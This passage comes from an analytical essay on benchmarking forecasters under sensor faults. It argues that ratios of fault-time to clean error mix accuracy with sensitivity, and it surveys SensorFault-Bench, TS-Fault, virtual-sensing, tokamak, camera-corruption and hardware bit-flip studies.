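| Time compression | Half the window runs ten times too fast, then repeats the last value |
| Stuck sensor | One reading repeats for almost the whole window |
| Missing data | The last valid reading fills a gap of about half the window |

For each fault, Windmann and colleagues test a model on 10,000 windows and draw a severity between 0 and 1 for each, with every value equally likely. Higher severity makes the fault stronger or longer and usually spreads it to more channels, up to half of them. Missing data always affects all channels. Averaging the squared errors gives one fault-time error per fault, MSE_p. The headline score is the largest of the eight ratios to the clean error, MSE_c:

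$$D_w = \max_p \frac{\mathrm{MSE}_p}{\mathrm{MSE}_c}$$

For each model's worst fault, the benchmark reports this ratio together with the clean error and the fault-time error. The worst fault can differ between models. On the Beijing data, for example, noise does the most damage to one forecaster and attenuation to another. On Traffic, missing data is the worst fault for six of the seven forecasters, so comparisons there are easier to interpret.

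The simplest of the seven forecasters, the seasonal naive forecaster, repeats the last reading or the last day of readings, whichever works better on clean data. DLinear is a linear model. GRU, ModernTCN, TSMixer and PatchTST are neural networks with four different designs. Chronos-2 is a large model already trained on many time series, and Windmann and colleagues use it without further training.

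### The case for dividing

Windmann and colleagues call the ratio "clean-controlled" and cite Taori et al. to justify it. That citation supports controlling for clean accuracy, but not with this ratio. Taori et al. used ordinary models to estimate how much a better clean score should help under the shift. Using the ratio means fixing that amount in advance, on the assumption that halving a forecaster's clean error also halves its error during faults if its robustness stays the same.

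Windmann and colleagues considered a fitted trend but object that seven forecasters per dataset are too few for a reliable fit, and that a model's score should not depend on which other models are in the comparison. These are good reasons to distrust the trend, but they don't show that the ratio removes the effect of clean error.

### Clean error against fault-time error

The correlations below provide a direct test. They come from ranking the seven forecasters on each dataset by their published scores, and do not appear in the paper itself. Lower is better for every score, so a positive correlation means that forecasters with lower clean error also tend to do better on the other measure.

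| Dataset | Clean and fault-time error | The same, with milder faults | Clean error and ratio | Clean error and increment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.71 | 0.89 | −0.57 | −0.18 |
| Penmanshiel | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| ETTh1 | 0.64 | 0.93 | −0.32 | −0.14 |
| Beijing | 0.11 | 0.46 | −0.54 | −0.39 |

On three datasets, forecasters with lower clean error mostly had lower fault-time error. On the Beijing data, there was almost no such relationship. TSMixer had the highest clean error there (0.359) but the second-lowest fault-time error (0.414), while DLinear had the third-lowest clean error (0.329) and the highest fault-time error (0.536).

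With only seven forecasters, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of the correlations under the standard severities reaches that.

In a check with milder faults, Windmann and colleagues lowered the average severity from a half to a third. The correlation between clean and fault-time error rose on every dataset and passed the threshold on three. This fits the squared-error decomposition in the previous section, because clean error makes up more of the total when the fault adds less. A benchmark with mild faults will therefore rank forecasters mostly by their clean accuracy.

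If the ratio removed the influence of clean error, its correlation with clean error should be close to zero. The correlation is close to zero on Penmanshiel but negative on the other three datasets, where forecasters with higher clean error tended to get lower, and therefore better, ratios. Subtracting clean error instead of dividing by it gave a higher correlation on all four datasets and brought it closer to zero on three. With so few forecasters, the consistent direction is more informative than any single value.

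### Where the ratio misleads

The scores on Traffic show how this happens. The increments are simple subtractions of the published errors.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchTST | 0.453 | 0.759 | 0.306 | 1.676 |
| ModernTCN | 0.575 | 0.728 | 0.153 | 1.265 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.602 | 1.150 | 0.548 | 1.911 |
| TSMixer | 0.631 | 0.814 | 0.183 | 1.290 |
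| DLinear | 0.684 | 0.806 | 0.122 | 1.177 |
| GRU | 0.726 | 0.932 | 0.206 | 1.284 |
| Seasonal naive | 1.270 | 1.537 | 0.267 | 1.210 |

The seasonal naive forecaster is more robust than GRU when measured by the ratio of error under faults to clean error (1.210 versus 1.284). But missing data, the worst fault for both, adds 0.267 to the naive forecaster's squared error and only 0.206 to GRU's. The naive forecaster also has a lower ratio than ModernTCN and TSMixer, but its error increases more than theirs. Its ratio is low because the denominator, its clean error, is so large.

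Windmann and colleagues recognise this effect when they compare the seasonal naive forecaster with PatchTST. They attribute the seasonal naive forecaster's lower ratio to its much larger clean error. This comparison is less clear-cut than the one with GRU, because the fault also adds slightly less error to the seasonal naive forecaster than to PatchTST.

In an appendix, they try a version of Taori et al.'s method. For each dataset, they average each forecaster's error over all eight faults and fit a straight line relating the logarithm of this average to the logarithm of clean error. A forecaster's score is how far its average error lies below the line. On the Traffic dataset, the seasonal naive forecaster ranks third of seven by average ratio but sixth by this score.

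The slope of the line explains the difference. Dividing by clean error favors neither accurate nor inaccurate forecasters only if the slope is 1. The published scores imply slopes of about 0.84 on Traffic, 0.85 on Beijing, 0.87 on ETTh1 and 1.0 on Penmanshiel. The Traffic line predicts an average ratio of 1.22 for a forecaster with PatchTST's clean error and 1.04 for one with the seasonal naive forecaster's clean error. The seasonal naive forecaster's actual average ratio is 1.09, which is lower than most of the others but higher than the line predicts for a forecaster with such high clean error.

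The worry about too few models is justified, though. Refitting the Traffic line without the seasonal naive forecaster lowers the slope from 0.84 to about 0.60. Both slopes are below 1, but a score that depends so much on one forecaster is too unstable to rank forecasters whose scores are close. The best forecaster on each of the four datasets is the same under both methods.

The benchmark also gives a real example of how the target's predictability affects the ratio. Windmann and colleagues repeated the ETTh1 test with the transformer's oil temperature as the only target, over both 96 hours and six. The faults, the input channels and the length of the history stayed the same. Chronos-2 is the clearest case, because nobody retrained it between the two tests:

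| Forecast length | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 hours | 0.119 | 0.200 | 0.081 | 1.69 |
| 6 hours | 0.019 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 5.97 |

Attenuation was the worst fault in both tests and added almost the same squared error in each. The ratio more than tripled because forecasting six hours ahead is much easier than forecasting 96. The other forecasters' ratios rose similarly, from 1.4 to 2.0 at 96 hours to 5.6 to 7.5 at six. Short forecasts have lower errors under the fault, but comparing the ratios would make them seem far more fragile.

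### Why the benchmark reports three numbers

Windmann and colleagues argue that clean error, fault-time error and the ratio measure different things and cannot replace one another. They do not suggest choosing a forecaster by its ratio alone. For deployment, they prioritize fault-time error when the size of the error matters, and recommend reading it alongside the other two. They also suggest comparing errors under a specific fault when that fault is of interest.

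On ETTh1, choosing a model by ratio alone would select GRU, which forecasts poorly. GRU has the lowest ratio, 1.064, and also the smallest increment, so its low sensitivity is real. But its clean error of 0.664 is worse than the seasonal naive forecaster's 0.634. DLinear's error under its own worst fault is 0.548, so it forecasts better with faulty sensors than GRU does with working ones.

Readers can avoid this mistake by using the three numbers together to calculate the increment. However, Windmann and colleagues recommend the ratio for comparing sensitivity when clean errors differ, which is when its built-in assumption matters most. The limitation they list is that the ratio omits the absolute size of the error, not that it depends on clean error.

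### Do robustness methods reduce sensitivity?

The benchmark also tests seven methods meant to make forecasters more robust. It compares the same kind of forecaster with and without each method, so the version without it is a natural choice for the parent model that Taori et al.'s relative robustness requires. The table shows average changes for some of the methods, and negative values are improvements. The changes in increment follow from the other two errors.

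| Method and dataset | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training, Penmanshiel | −0.005 | −0.026 | −0.021 | −0.059 |
| PGD training, Beijing | +0.004 | −0.038 | −0.042 | −0.136 |
| PGD training, Traffic | −0.020 | −0.016 | +0.004 | +0.023 |
| RevIN, Traffic | −0.063 | +0.071 | +0.134 | +0.267 |
| Ensemble, Beijing | −0.009 | −0.009 | 0.000 | +0.007 |

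PGD training is a form of adversarial training that uses projected gradient descent to compute the attacks. On Beijing and Penmanshiel, it reduced fault-time error by much more than any change in clean error could explain. The improvement held in all three of Windmann and colleagues' training runs, each with a different random seed. This is good evidence that a method can make a forecaster less sensitive to faults, at least where noise and other distorted values are the main problem.

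On Traffic, PGD training lowered both clean and fault-time error, so a user would prefer the new forecasters with or without faults. The ratio of fault-time to clean error still rose, because clean error fell by slightly more. The clearest example is TSMixer, whose clean error fell from 0.631 to 0.570 and fault-time error from 0.814 to 0.783, while its ratio rose from 1.29 to 1.37. The error added by faults also rose, from 0.183 to 0.213, so TSMixer did become somewhat more sensitive, but about a third of the rise in its ratio comes only from the lower clean error. The average gain under faults is also fragile, since fault-time error rose by 0.012 in one of the other two training runs.

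On Traffic, reversible instance normalisation (RevIN) lowered clean error and raised error during faults for all four forecasters tested with it, so the choice of measure cannot explain their greater sensitivity to faults. RevIN subtracts each channel's average over the input window, divides by the channel's standard deviation, makes the forecast on this scale and then reverses the two steps. This helps when the normal level of a channel changes over time. But if a drifting sensor reads 0.75 too high throughout the window, its average is also 0.75 too high. Subtracting that average removes the offset from the model's input, and the last step adds the whole 0.75 to the forecast. Windmann and colleagues suggest that altered averages and standard deviations explain RevIN's problems with drifting and stuck sensors, although they have not isolated the cause.

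A method that is more sensitive to faults can still be a good choice. On ETTh1, RevIN lowered GRU's clean error from 0.664 to 0.523 and its fault-time error from 0.707 to 0.667. Clean error fell more, so the gap between the two more than tripled and their ratio rose from 1.06 to 1.27. Both errors also fell in the other two training runs. With milder faults on Traffic, RevIN lowered clean error by 0.063 and left average fault-time error about the same.

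Ensembles average the forecasts of several models. On the Beijing data, this lowered clean error and fault-time error by the same 0.009, as we would expect from a method that improves forecasts in general without changing their sensitivity to faults. The ratio of fault-time error to clean error rose slightly, so by that measure the ensemble is slightly less robust, even though both errors fell. This result comes from the main training run only. The other two runs gave very different changes in fault-time error, mostly because of one unstable forecaster.

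### Equal clean error, unequal damage

That unstable forecaster was PatchTST on the Beijing data. Windmann and colleagues trained it three times, searching for the best settings each time.

| Training run | Clean error | Fault-time error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.338 | 0.465 | 1.38 |
| Second | 0.333 | 1.154 | 3.46 |
| Third | 0.330 | 0.445 | 1.35 |

Clean error hardly changed between runs, so it cannot explain why the second model's error under faults was about two and a half times that of the other two. The second model's worst fault was a single spike, while the other two did worst under noise.

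Windmann and colleagues tested all 14 versions from the second run whose clean validation loss was within 3% of the best. The four that combined a large internal representation with a high learning rate were all most vulnerable to spikes and had an average ratio of 2.39. The other ten were most vulnerable to noise and averaged 1.33. The two groups had almost identical average clean errors, 0.340 and 0.336. The benchmark's rule selects the version with the best clean validation loss, and that version was the most fragile of the 14.

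Miller and colleagues found that changes in size and training settings moved many image classifiers along a common line, but here such changes moved forecasters far off any line that clean error could predict. This result is closer to the one for tumour images in Camelyon17, where models with the same clean accuracy could perform very differently at a new hospital. The ratio is also reliable here because the clean errors are nearly equal, so dividing, subtracting and comparing with a trend all identify the same fragile models.

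### An earlier framework from the same group

Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, had already used a ratio, but with clean error on top, so that higher scores were better. For a fault d at severity s, the relative performance on one window is

$$\mu_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{\text{clean error} + \varepsilon}{\text{error under the fault} + \varepsilon},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Averaging over windows and over all severities from 0 to 1 gives a score R_d for each fault. The overall score is the product over all faults:

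$$R = \prod_d R_d$$

A score of 1 means that the faults do no harm overall. The per-fault scores are multiplied together, so small losses compound. For example, a model that scores 0.9 on each of ten faults gets 0.35. A collapse under one fault also pulls down the whole score.

The 2025 study tested nine forecasters on six datasets. DLinear had the lowest average error on the clean test data, 0.259, and also the lowest robustness score, 0.275. LSTM, a recurrent network, had the highest robustness score, 0.641, but its clean error of 0.502 was nearly twice DLinear's. Windmann and colleagues concluded that DLinear forecasts well but is highly vulnerable to faults.

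Across the nine averages, clean error and the robustness score have a correlation of about 0.52, so worse forecasters tended to score higher. We would expect this pattern from a ratio that increases with clean error, but it would also appear if the better forecasters relied more on the faulty sensors. The published averages do not include the errors under faults, so we cannot use them to distinguish the two explanations. The correlation is also weak evidence because it is not statistically significant with nine models and drops to about 0.25 without DLinear.

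Mamba, another neural network, had by far the highest clean error (0.718). The 2025 paper's discussion calls it poor in both accuracy and robustness, but its robustness score of 0.519 is the fourth highest of the nine. SensorFault-Bench improves on this framework by reporting clean and fault-time error beside the ratio, so readers can check such cases.

### Other tests of forecasters

In a larger test, *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) report that forecasters that rank better on clean error tend to rank worse on robustness, measured by the typical percentage increase in error under faults. They compared 21 forecasters on six datasets under four kinds of simulated fault, each at five levels of difficulty. They forecast every window from both clean and faulty readings and compared both forecasts with the same true future.

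That conclusion depends heavily on dividing error under faults by clean error. Calculated from the published averages, the rank correlation of clean error with this ratio is −0.48, but with error under faults it is only 0.05. Forecasters that were more accurate on clean data did about as well as the others under these faults, but dividing by their smaller clean errors made them look more fragile. The forecaster that repeats the last value ranks last of 21 on clean data and 18th by error under faults, but fourth for robustness.

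Zhao and colleagues warn that comparing models only by the ratio to clean error can mislead, so they also report the increase in error. Faults add 21.1 to the squared error of N-BEATS, a neural network with the lowest clean error in the test, and 23.2 to that of FEDformer. The ratios are 55 and 23, so FEDformer looks more than twice as robust by that measure, even though its error rose slightly more.

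No adjustment could remove some of the differences in their results. Under faults, the average error of LSTM rose from 0.73 to 0.78 and that of GRU from 0.68 to 0.78. The error of TimesFM, a large pretrained model with the second-lowest clean error, rose from 0.52 to 163. Almost all of the damage came from two of the four kinds of fault. In one of them, the readings appear to show a lasting change in trend and seasonal pattern, with gaps around the change, but the true values continue as before. A model that follows recent trends closely will make large errors on this fault, although following them would help if the change were real.

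Of the other two kinds of fault, a brief distorted event raised errors by at most 18% on average, and a false relationship between channels raised them by at most 3%. Under both, the forecasters ranked in nearly the same order as on clean data. As in SensorFault-Bench, clean error predicted the ranking under faults best when the faults did little harm.

In the position paper *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing*, Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue that random noise and random gaps are poor substitutes for the failures that happen in practice. They want each test case to specify a realistic scenario, the exact fault and its difficulty. This would make tests more relevant, but it would not separate a model's clean accuracy from its sensitivity to faults.

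The same problem of interpretation arises in papers that introduce new methods. *Towards Robust Time Series Learning via Capacity-Centric Modulation* (2026) reports that a new training method lowered forecasting error under noise and missing readings for every network tested. For the Informer network, error fell by 46.0% on average, with the largest reduction, 48.2%, at the second-mildest of five corruption levels. A gain that peaks under fairly mild corruption looks more like better forecasting in general than lower sensitivity to corruption. The paper treats gains measured at the same corruption level as a steadier sign of robustness than how steeply a model's error rises with corruption. These gains show that the method is useful on corrupted data, but a method that improved every forecast equally would also produce them.

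*SynTSBench* (2025) addresses a different complication, noise that also affects the values to be predicted. It adds noise to artificial signals and measures the error of twelve forecasters against both the noisy observations and the true signal. At the most extreme setting, the noise has ten times the power of the signal. If the signal has a variance of 1, a perfect forecaster would have an error of 0 against the true signal and 10 against the observations. A forecaster that always predicted the signal's average would have errors of 1 and 11, so it would look only 10% worse than the perfect one when measured against the observations.

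## How should a fault test separate accuracy from sensitivity?

A fault test can separate accuracy from sensitivity by running each model on the same data with and without the fault, then comparing models that are otherwise alike. No single score can support every claim, so the tester has to first state the claim being tested.

### State the claim first

Someone testing a new method may want to show that it improves forecasts when sensors fail, or that it makes sensor failures do less damage. Suppose the method changes a forecaster's squared errors like this:

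| | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.4 |
| With the new method | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.5 |

The developers can claim that the method improves forecasts with and without the fault, but not that it reduces the damage from the fault, which adds 0.20 to the error of both versions. A critic who saw only the ratio would also be wrong to call the new version more fragile, since the ratio rose only because the clean error fell. Publishing the errors with and without the fault lets readers calculate both the increment and the ratio.

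Even the increment does not measure sensitivity alone, because it includes the cross term. With simulated faults, the tester has forecasts from both clean and faulty readings for every window, and can also report the average squared difference between them. If the method cut that difference from 0.20 to 0.10 and the increment stayed at 0.20, the fault would move the new forecasts less but more often in the direction of their existing errors. The developers could then claim that the method made the forecasts less sensitive to the fault, but not that it reduced the error the fault adds.

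### Compare each model with its parent

Comparing a model with its parent removes differences in design and training data, provided that the settings of both are tuned with similar effort. Windmann and colleagues choose every model by its clean validation error, so no method can be tuned to the test faults. They give methods that train on faulty data seven other kinds of fault and reserve the eight scored kinds for testing.

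Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, tested models that estimate a hard-to-measure quantity from other sensors, such as heart rate from a wristband. They simulated ten kinds of sensor fault on nine datasets and applied three robustness methods to TST, a transformer network. One of these methods, adversarial training, improved the ratio on all nine datasets but raised the average error under faults on five of them.

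The heart-rate results show the difference clearly. These are root-mean-square errors in beats per minute:

| | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TST | 6.9 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 1.82 |
| TST with adversarial training | 13.1 | 15.4 | 2.3 | 1.18 |

Adversarial training made the network less sensitive to faults, but also less accurate both with and without them. Part of the change may come from tuning. Brandt and colleagues chose the adversarial training settings partly by performance under three simulated faults, but chose the parent's settings by clean error alone. They had a good reason not to tune adversarial training on clean error alone, since that would have favoured settings that almost turned it off.

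### Find out what ordinary models achieve

The comparison with the parent doesn't show whether another way of lowering clean error would have helped as much. In the invented example, the tester could train a larger version of the parent until its clean error is also 0.40. If the larger model's fault-time error is 0.60, the same as the new method's, then the new method has no special effect on faults. If the larger model's fault-time error is 0.68, that is evidence that the new method lowers sensitivity.

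With dozens of ordinary models, the tester can fit a baseline trend line and report how far the new model lies from it. The margin of error on that distance should cover uncertainty in both the model's score and the line. Taori and colleagues drew a 99.5% confidence interval around each accuracy and refitted their line to 1,000 random resamples of the standard models to get a 95% band. The tester can also refit the line with each ordinary model left out in turn. If any refit puts the new model on the other side of the line, there are too few ordinary models to establish a trend.

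With only a few models, it is better to compare those with nearly equal clean error. Five of the models that Brandt and colleagues tested on estimating tyre temperature happen to match within 4%:

| Model | Clean error | Fault-time error | Increment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 3.74 | 4.44 | 0.70 | 1.19 |
| TST | 3.79 | 8.17 | 4.38 | 2.16 |
| xLSTM-Mixer | 3.79 | 4.47 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
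| CatBoost | 3.84 | 5.00 | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| PatchTSMixer | 3.88 | 7.92 | 4.04 | 2.04 |

Clean error cannot explain why faults hurt TST and PatchTSMixer so much more than the other models, and the same two models are fragile by every measure. The test set has only 280 windows, so the true clean errors may differ by more than those in the table, but the gaps under faults are far larger than that uncertainty.

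Before looking at the fault results, the tester should decide how close two models' clean errors must be to count as a match. The tester should pick the matches on validation data, because matches picked on the test set would partly reflect luck. Matching also leaves out some models, such as ModernTCN, which had a clean error of 2.36 on the tyre task. No other model came close enough for a fair comparison.

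### Include a forecaster that ignores its sensors

A forecaster that always predicts the average is useless, but its ratio and increment are perfect because the fault doesn't change its error. If the target in the invented example has a variance of 1, this forecaster's error is 1.00 with or without the fault. Including it in the results table shows readers why they shouldn't rank models by either measure alone.

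Brandt and colleagues divide each model's average error under faults by the error of a constant predictor. This doesn't change the models' ranking on a dataset, because the constant predictor's error is the same for all of them. They also look for the mildest severity at which a fault in a single sensor makes a model no better than the constant predictor. Every model reached that point on at least one dataset, often at the lowest severity tested.

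The check reveals a failure that doesn't show in the ratio. One of the three robustness methods trains TST to reconstruct corrupted readings before it learns the main task. On heart rate, this improved the ratio from 1.82 to 1.52. But the average error under faults was 23.5 beats per minute, slightly worse than the error of about 22.8 from always predicting the average heart rate.

### Repeat the training

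A method can look effective because its parent had an unlucky training run. Windmann and colleagues tested fault augmentation, which adds simulated faults to the training data, in three runs with different random seeds. On the Beijing air-quality data, it changed the average ratio by −0.04, −0.22 and +0.01. Most of the improvement in the second run came from its fragile PatchTST parent, whose ratio fell from 3.46 to 2.45. Without PatchTST, the changes were −0.03, −0.02 and −0.03.

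The tester has to retrain both the parent and the modified model. Resampling the test windows gives a useful margin of error for one trained model, but it doesn't measure how much the results would change with another training run. Brandt and colleagues used one seed throughout, so small differences between their models may disappear when the models are retrained.

### Set a limit where safety depends on one

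Some applications need a fixed level of performance, no matter how little a model's performance drops from its own clean score. If a plant in the invented example can tolerate a squared error of up to 0.65, the parent fails during the fault and the new version passes, even though the fault adds the same error to both.

*Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (Gupta, 2026) gives a real example from a tokamak, a fusion device that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. A sudden loss of confinement can damage the machine, and a controller needs 50 to 100 milliseconds of warning to shut it down safely. With every sensor working, the four models gave average warnings of 12.6 to 15.2 milliseconds. These warnings were too short even before any fault was simulated, and a ratio of faulted to clean performance would not show this. Gupta notes that the forecasting task's short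 horizon may be part of the reason.

The right measure also depends on what the model is for. An LSTM network raised the alarm in 52% of 50 test runs with complete data, but in none when the last quarter of the readings was missing. Filling the gap with average values raised the rate to 100%, although the same method had increased the forecasting error when half the readings were missing. All 50 runs ended in a loss of confinement, so Gupta could not measure false alarms. An alarm that always sounds would also score 100%, so this result needs to be compared with that trivial baseline.

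### Do simulated faults stand in for recorded ones?

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness to synthetic changes was at most a weak guide to robustness on natural shifts. Similarly, a forecaster that copes with simulated drift might fail when a real sensor drifts. Windmann and colleagues regard their benchmark as a first screening and say that models must be validated against recorded faults before deployment. They suggest field studies to check whether models rank in the same order under simulated and recorded faults.

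Recorded faults are harder to use because nobody knows what the broken sensor should have read. A second sensor measuring the same thing can help, but it may fail too. *Physics-informed machine learning for sensor fault detection with flight test data* (2020) tests a fault detector on simulated and real failures, and a backup sensor appeared to malfunction for part of one flight. The study measures how well the detector finds faults but doesn't measure how much they harm a forecast.

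Preparing a benchmark's data can also remove the worst recorded faults. Windmann and colleagues looked for long stretches of nearly complete data before simulating faults. Every channel they dropped from the wind-turbine data for missing readings had a gap of more than 35 days, while their simulated outage lasts at most about 48 hours. Excluding the long gaps makes the experiment cleaner, but the results provide little evidence about long outages.

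*FactoryNet* (2026), a collection of real and simulated robot data, has a different selection problem. Its developers simulated events such as collisions and dropped parts, then rejected 6,072 fault recordings, 5,138 of them because the fault left no trace. This ensures that every fault label matches a physical effect, but it also excludes the subtlest faults. A model's average loss on the remaining faults could therefore overstate the harm from faults in general.

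Real sensors also often fail together. Gupta examined 300 recorded tokamak runs and found that two instruments lost data at the same time because they shared a trigger. Windmann and colleagues mention a buoy whose low battery affected every temperature sensor. Brandt and colleagues corrupt only one sensor at a time, so a model that uses a second sensor as a backup may look safer in their test than it would be on that buoy.

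The timing of a gap can matter more than its length. Removing the first 60% of the input window hardly changed the LSTM's error, but removing the last 20% more than tripled it. The recorded gaps in the tokamak data mostly came at the start of a run, but Gupta tested late gaps because heat and electromagnetic interference can disable sensors as the plasma becomes unstable. That is a good reason for the test, though the 300 recorded runs do not show how often late gaps occur.

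The evidence for cameras is more direct. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took models that label every pixel of a street scene and compared their scores on artificially corrupted images with their scores on photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness.

| Simulated change | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
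|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are, on average, a reliable stand-in for real ones. But they correlate raw scores, and a generally better model should score higher on both. If clean accuracy had a correlation of 0.85 with each score, for example, the correlation between the two scores after controlling for clean accuracy would be only 0.13. Simulated frost also predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, so we can't reliably tell from a simulation's name which real conditions it can stand in for.

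Tests with a real camera are also artificial in some ways. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 photographs on a screen and photographed them again under different lighting and camera settings. A later dataset used printed pictures instead. Lens, a method that chooses the camera's exposure to suit the classifier, did much better on that dataset than ordinary automatic exposure.

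Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, rephotographed 20 of the same pictures with four combinations of print size and zoom. On the original photographs of those pictures, Lens scored 49.0% and automatic exposure 28.4%. In all four new set-ups, automatic exposure led by 0.6 to 1.6 points. Larger prints alone raised its accuracy from 54% to 86%. Twenty pictures are too few to establish how good Lens is, but the results show that a large advantage in one physical test may depend on how the testers took the photographs.

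### Faults in the hardware

Faults can also occur in the computer that runs the model. Chips store a network's weights as bits, which radiation or unstable voltage can flip. In the common 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, while flipping the last bit changes it by less than a ten-millionth. The effect also depends on the original value, since flipping the highest exponent bit of 2.0 gives 0. *TreeFI* (2026) found the same dependence in a small image classifier, where flipping one particular bit did severe damage for some values and none for others.

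Fault tests usually adjust only lightly for clean accuracy, or not at all. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) flips random bits and averages the loss of accuracy over repeated trials, so it adjusts by subtraction. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) plots raw accuracy against the fault rate. In its tests on ten-class datasets, accuracy eventually levelled off at 10%, the score for guessing. At that point, a network that started at 99% has lost 89 points and one that started at 70% has lost 60. The difference reflects only their clean accuracy, so subtraction is misleading at high fault rates.

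A fault test can also compare a network with its parent. *From Arithmetic to Logic* (2026) changes one feature of a network at a time, such as its width or numerical precision, and runs about 100 trials at each fault rate. Averaging the trials evens out chance differences in which bits flip, but it does not remove the effect of clean accuracy if a wider network is also more accurate, so the clean scores should still be reported with the fault results.

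*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (2025) found that flipping bits in the weights that contributed most to the output did more harm than flipping bits in the largest weights. A test on random weights may therefore badly underestimate the damage from a deliberate attack. Simulated fault rates may also differ from those of a physical chip. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) warns that even rates measured on reprogrammable prototype chips do not apply directly to finished chips, because faults enter the two in different ways.

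### When fault-time error is enough

Someone choosing a forecaster mostly needs to know its error in the conditions they expect, and adjusting for clean error can distract from that. On the Traffic data from SensorFault-Bench, for example, PatchTST has a much worse ratio than ModernTCN but also a much lower clean error, so it is the better choice where sensors rarely fail.

The heart-rate test shows even more clearly that choosing a model by ratio can mean rejecting the best one. ModernTCN had the worst ratio of the nine models, at 2.19, but its average error under faults was 5.3 beats per minute, lower than any other model's error with all its sensors working.

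Sensitivity still matters to a buyer who expects faults worse than the test's average. At just under half of full severity, at least one fault in a single sensor made ModernTCN no more accurate than always predicting the average heart rate. A buyer whose wristbands are prone to that fault should compare the models' errors under it directly.
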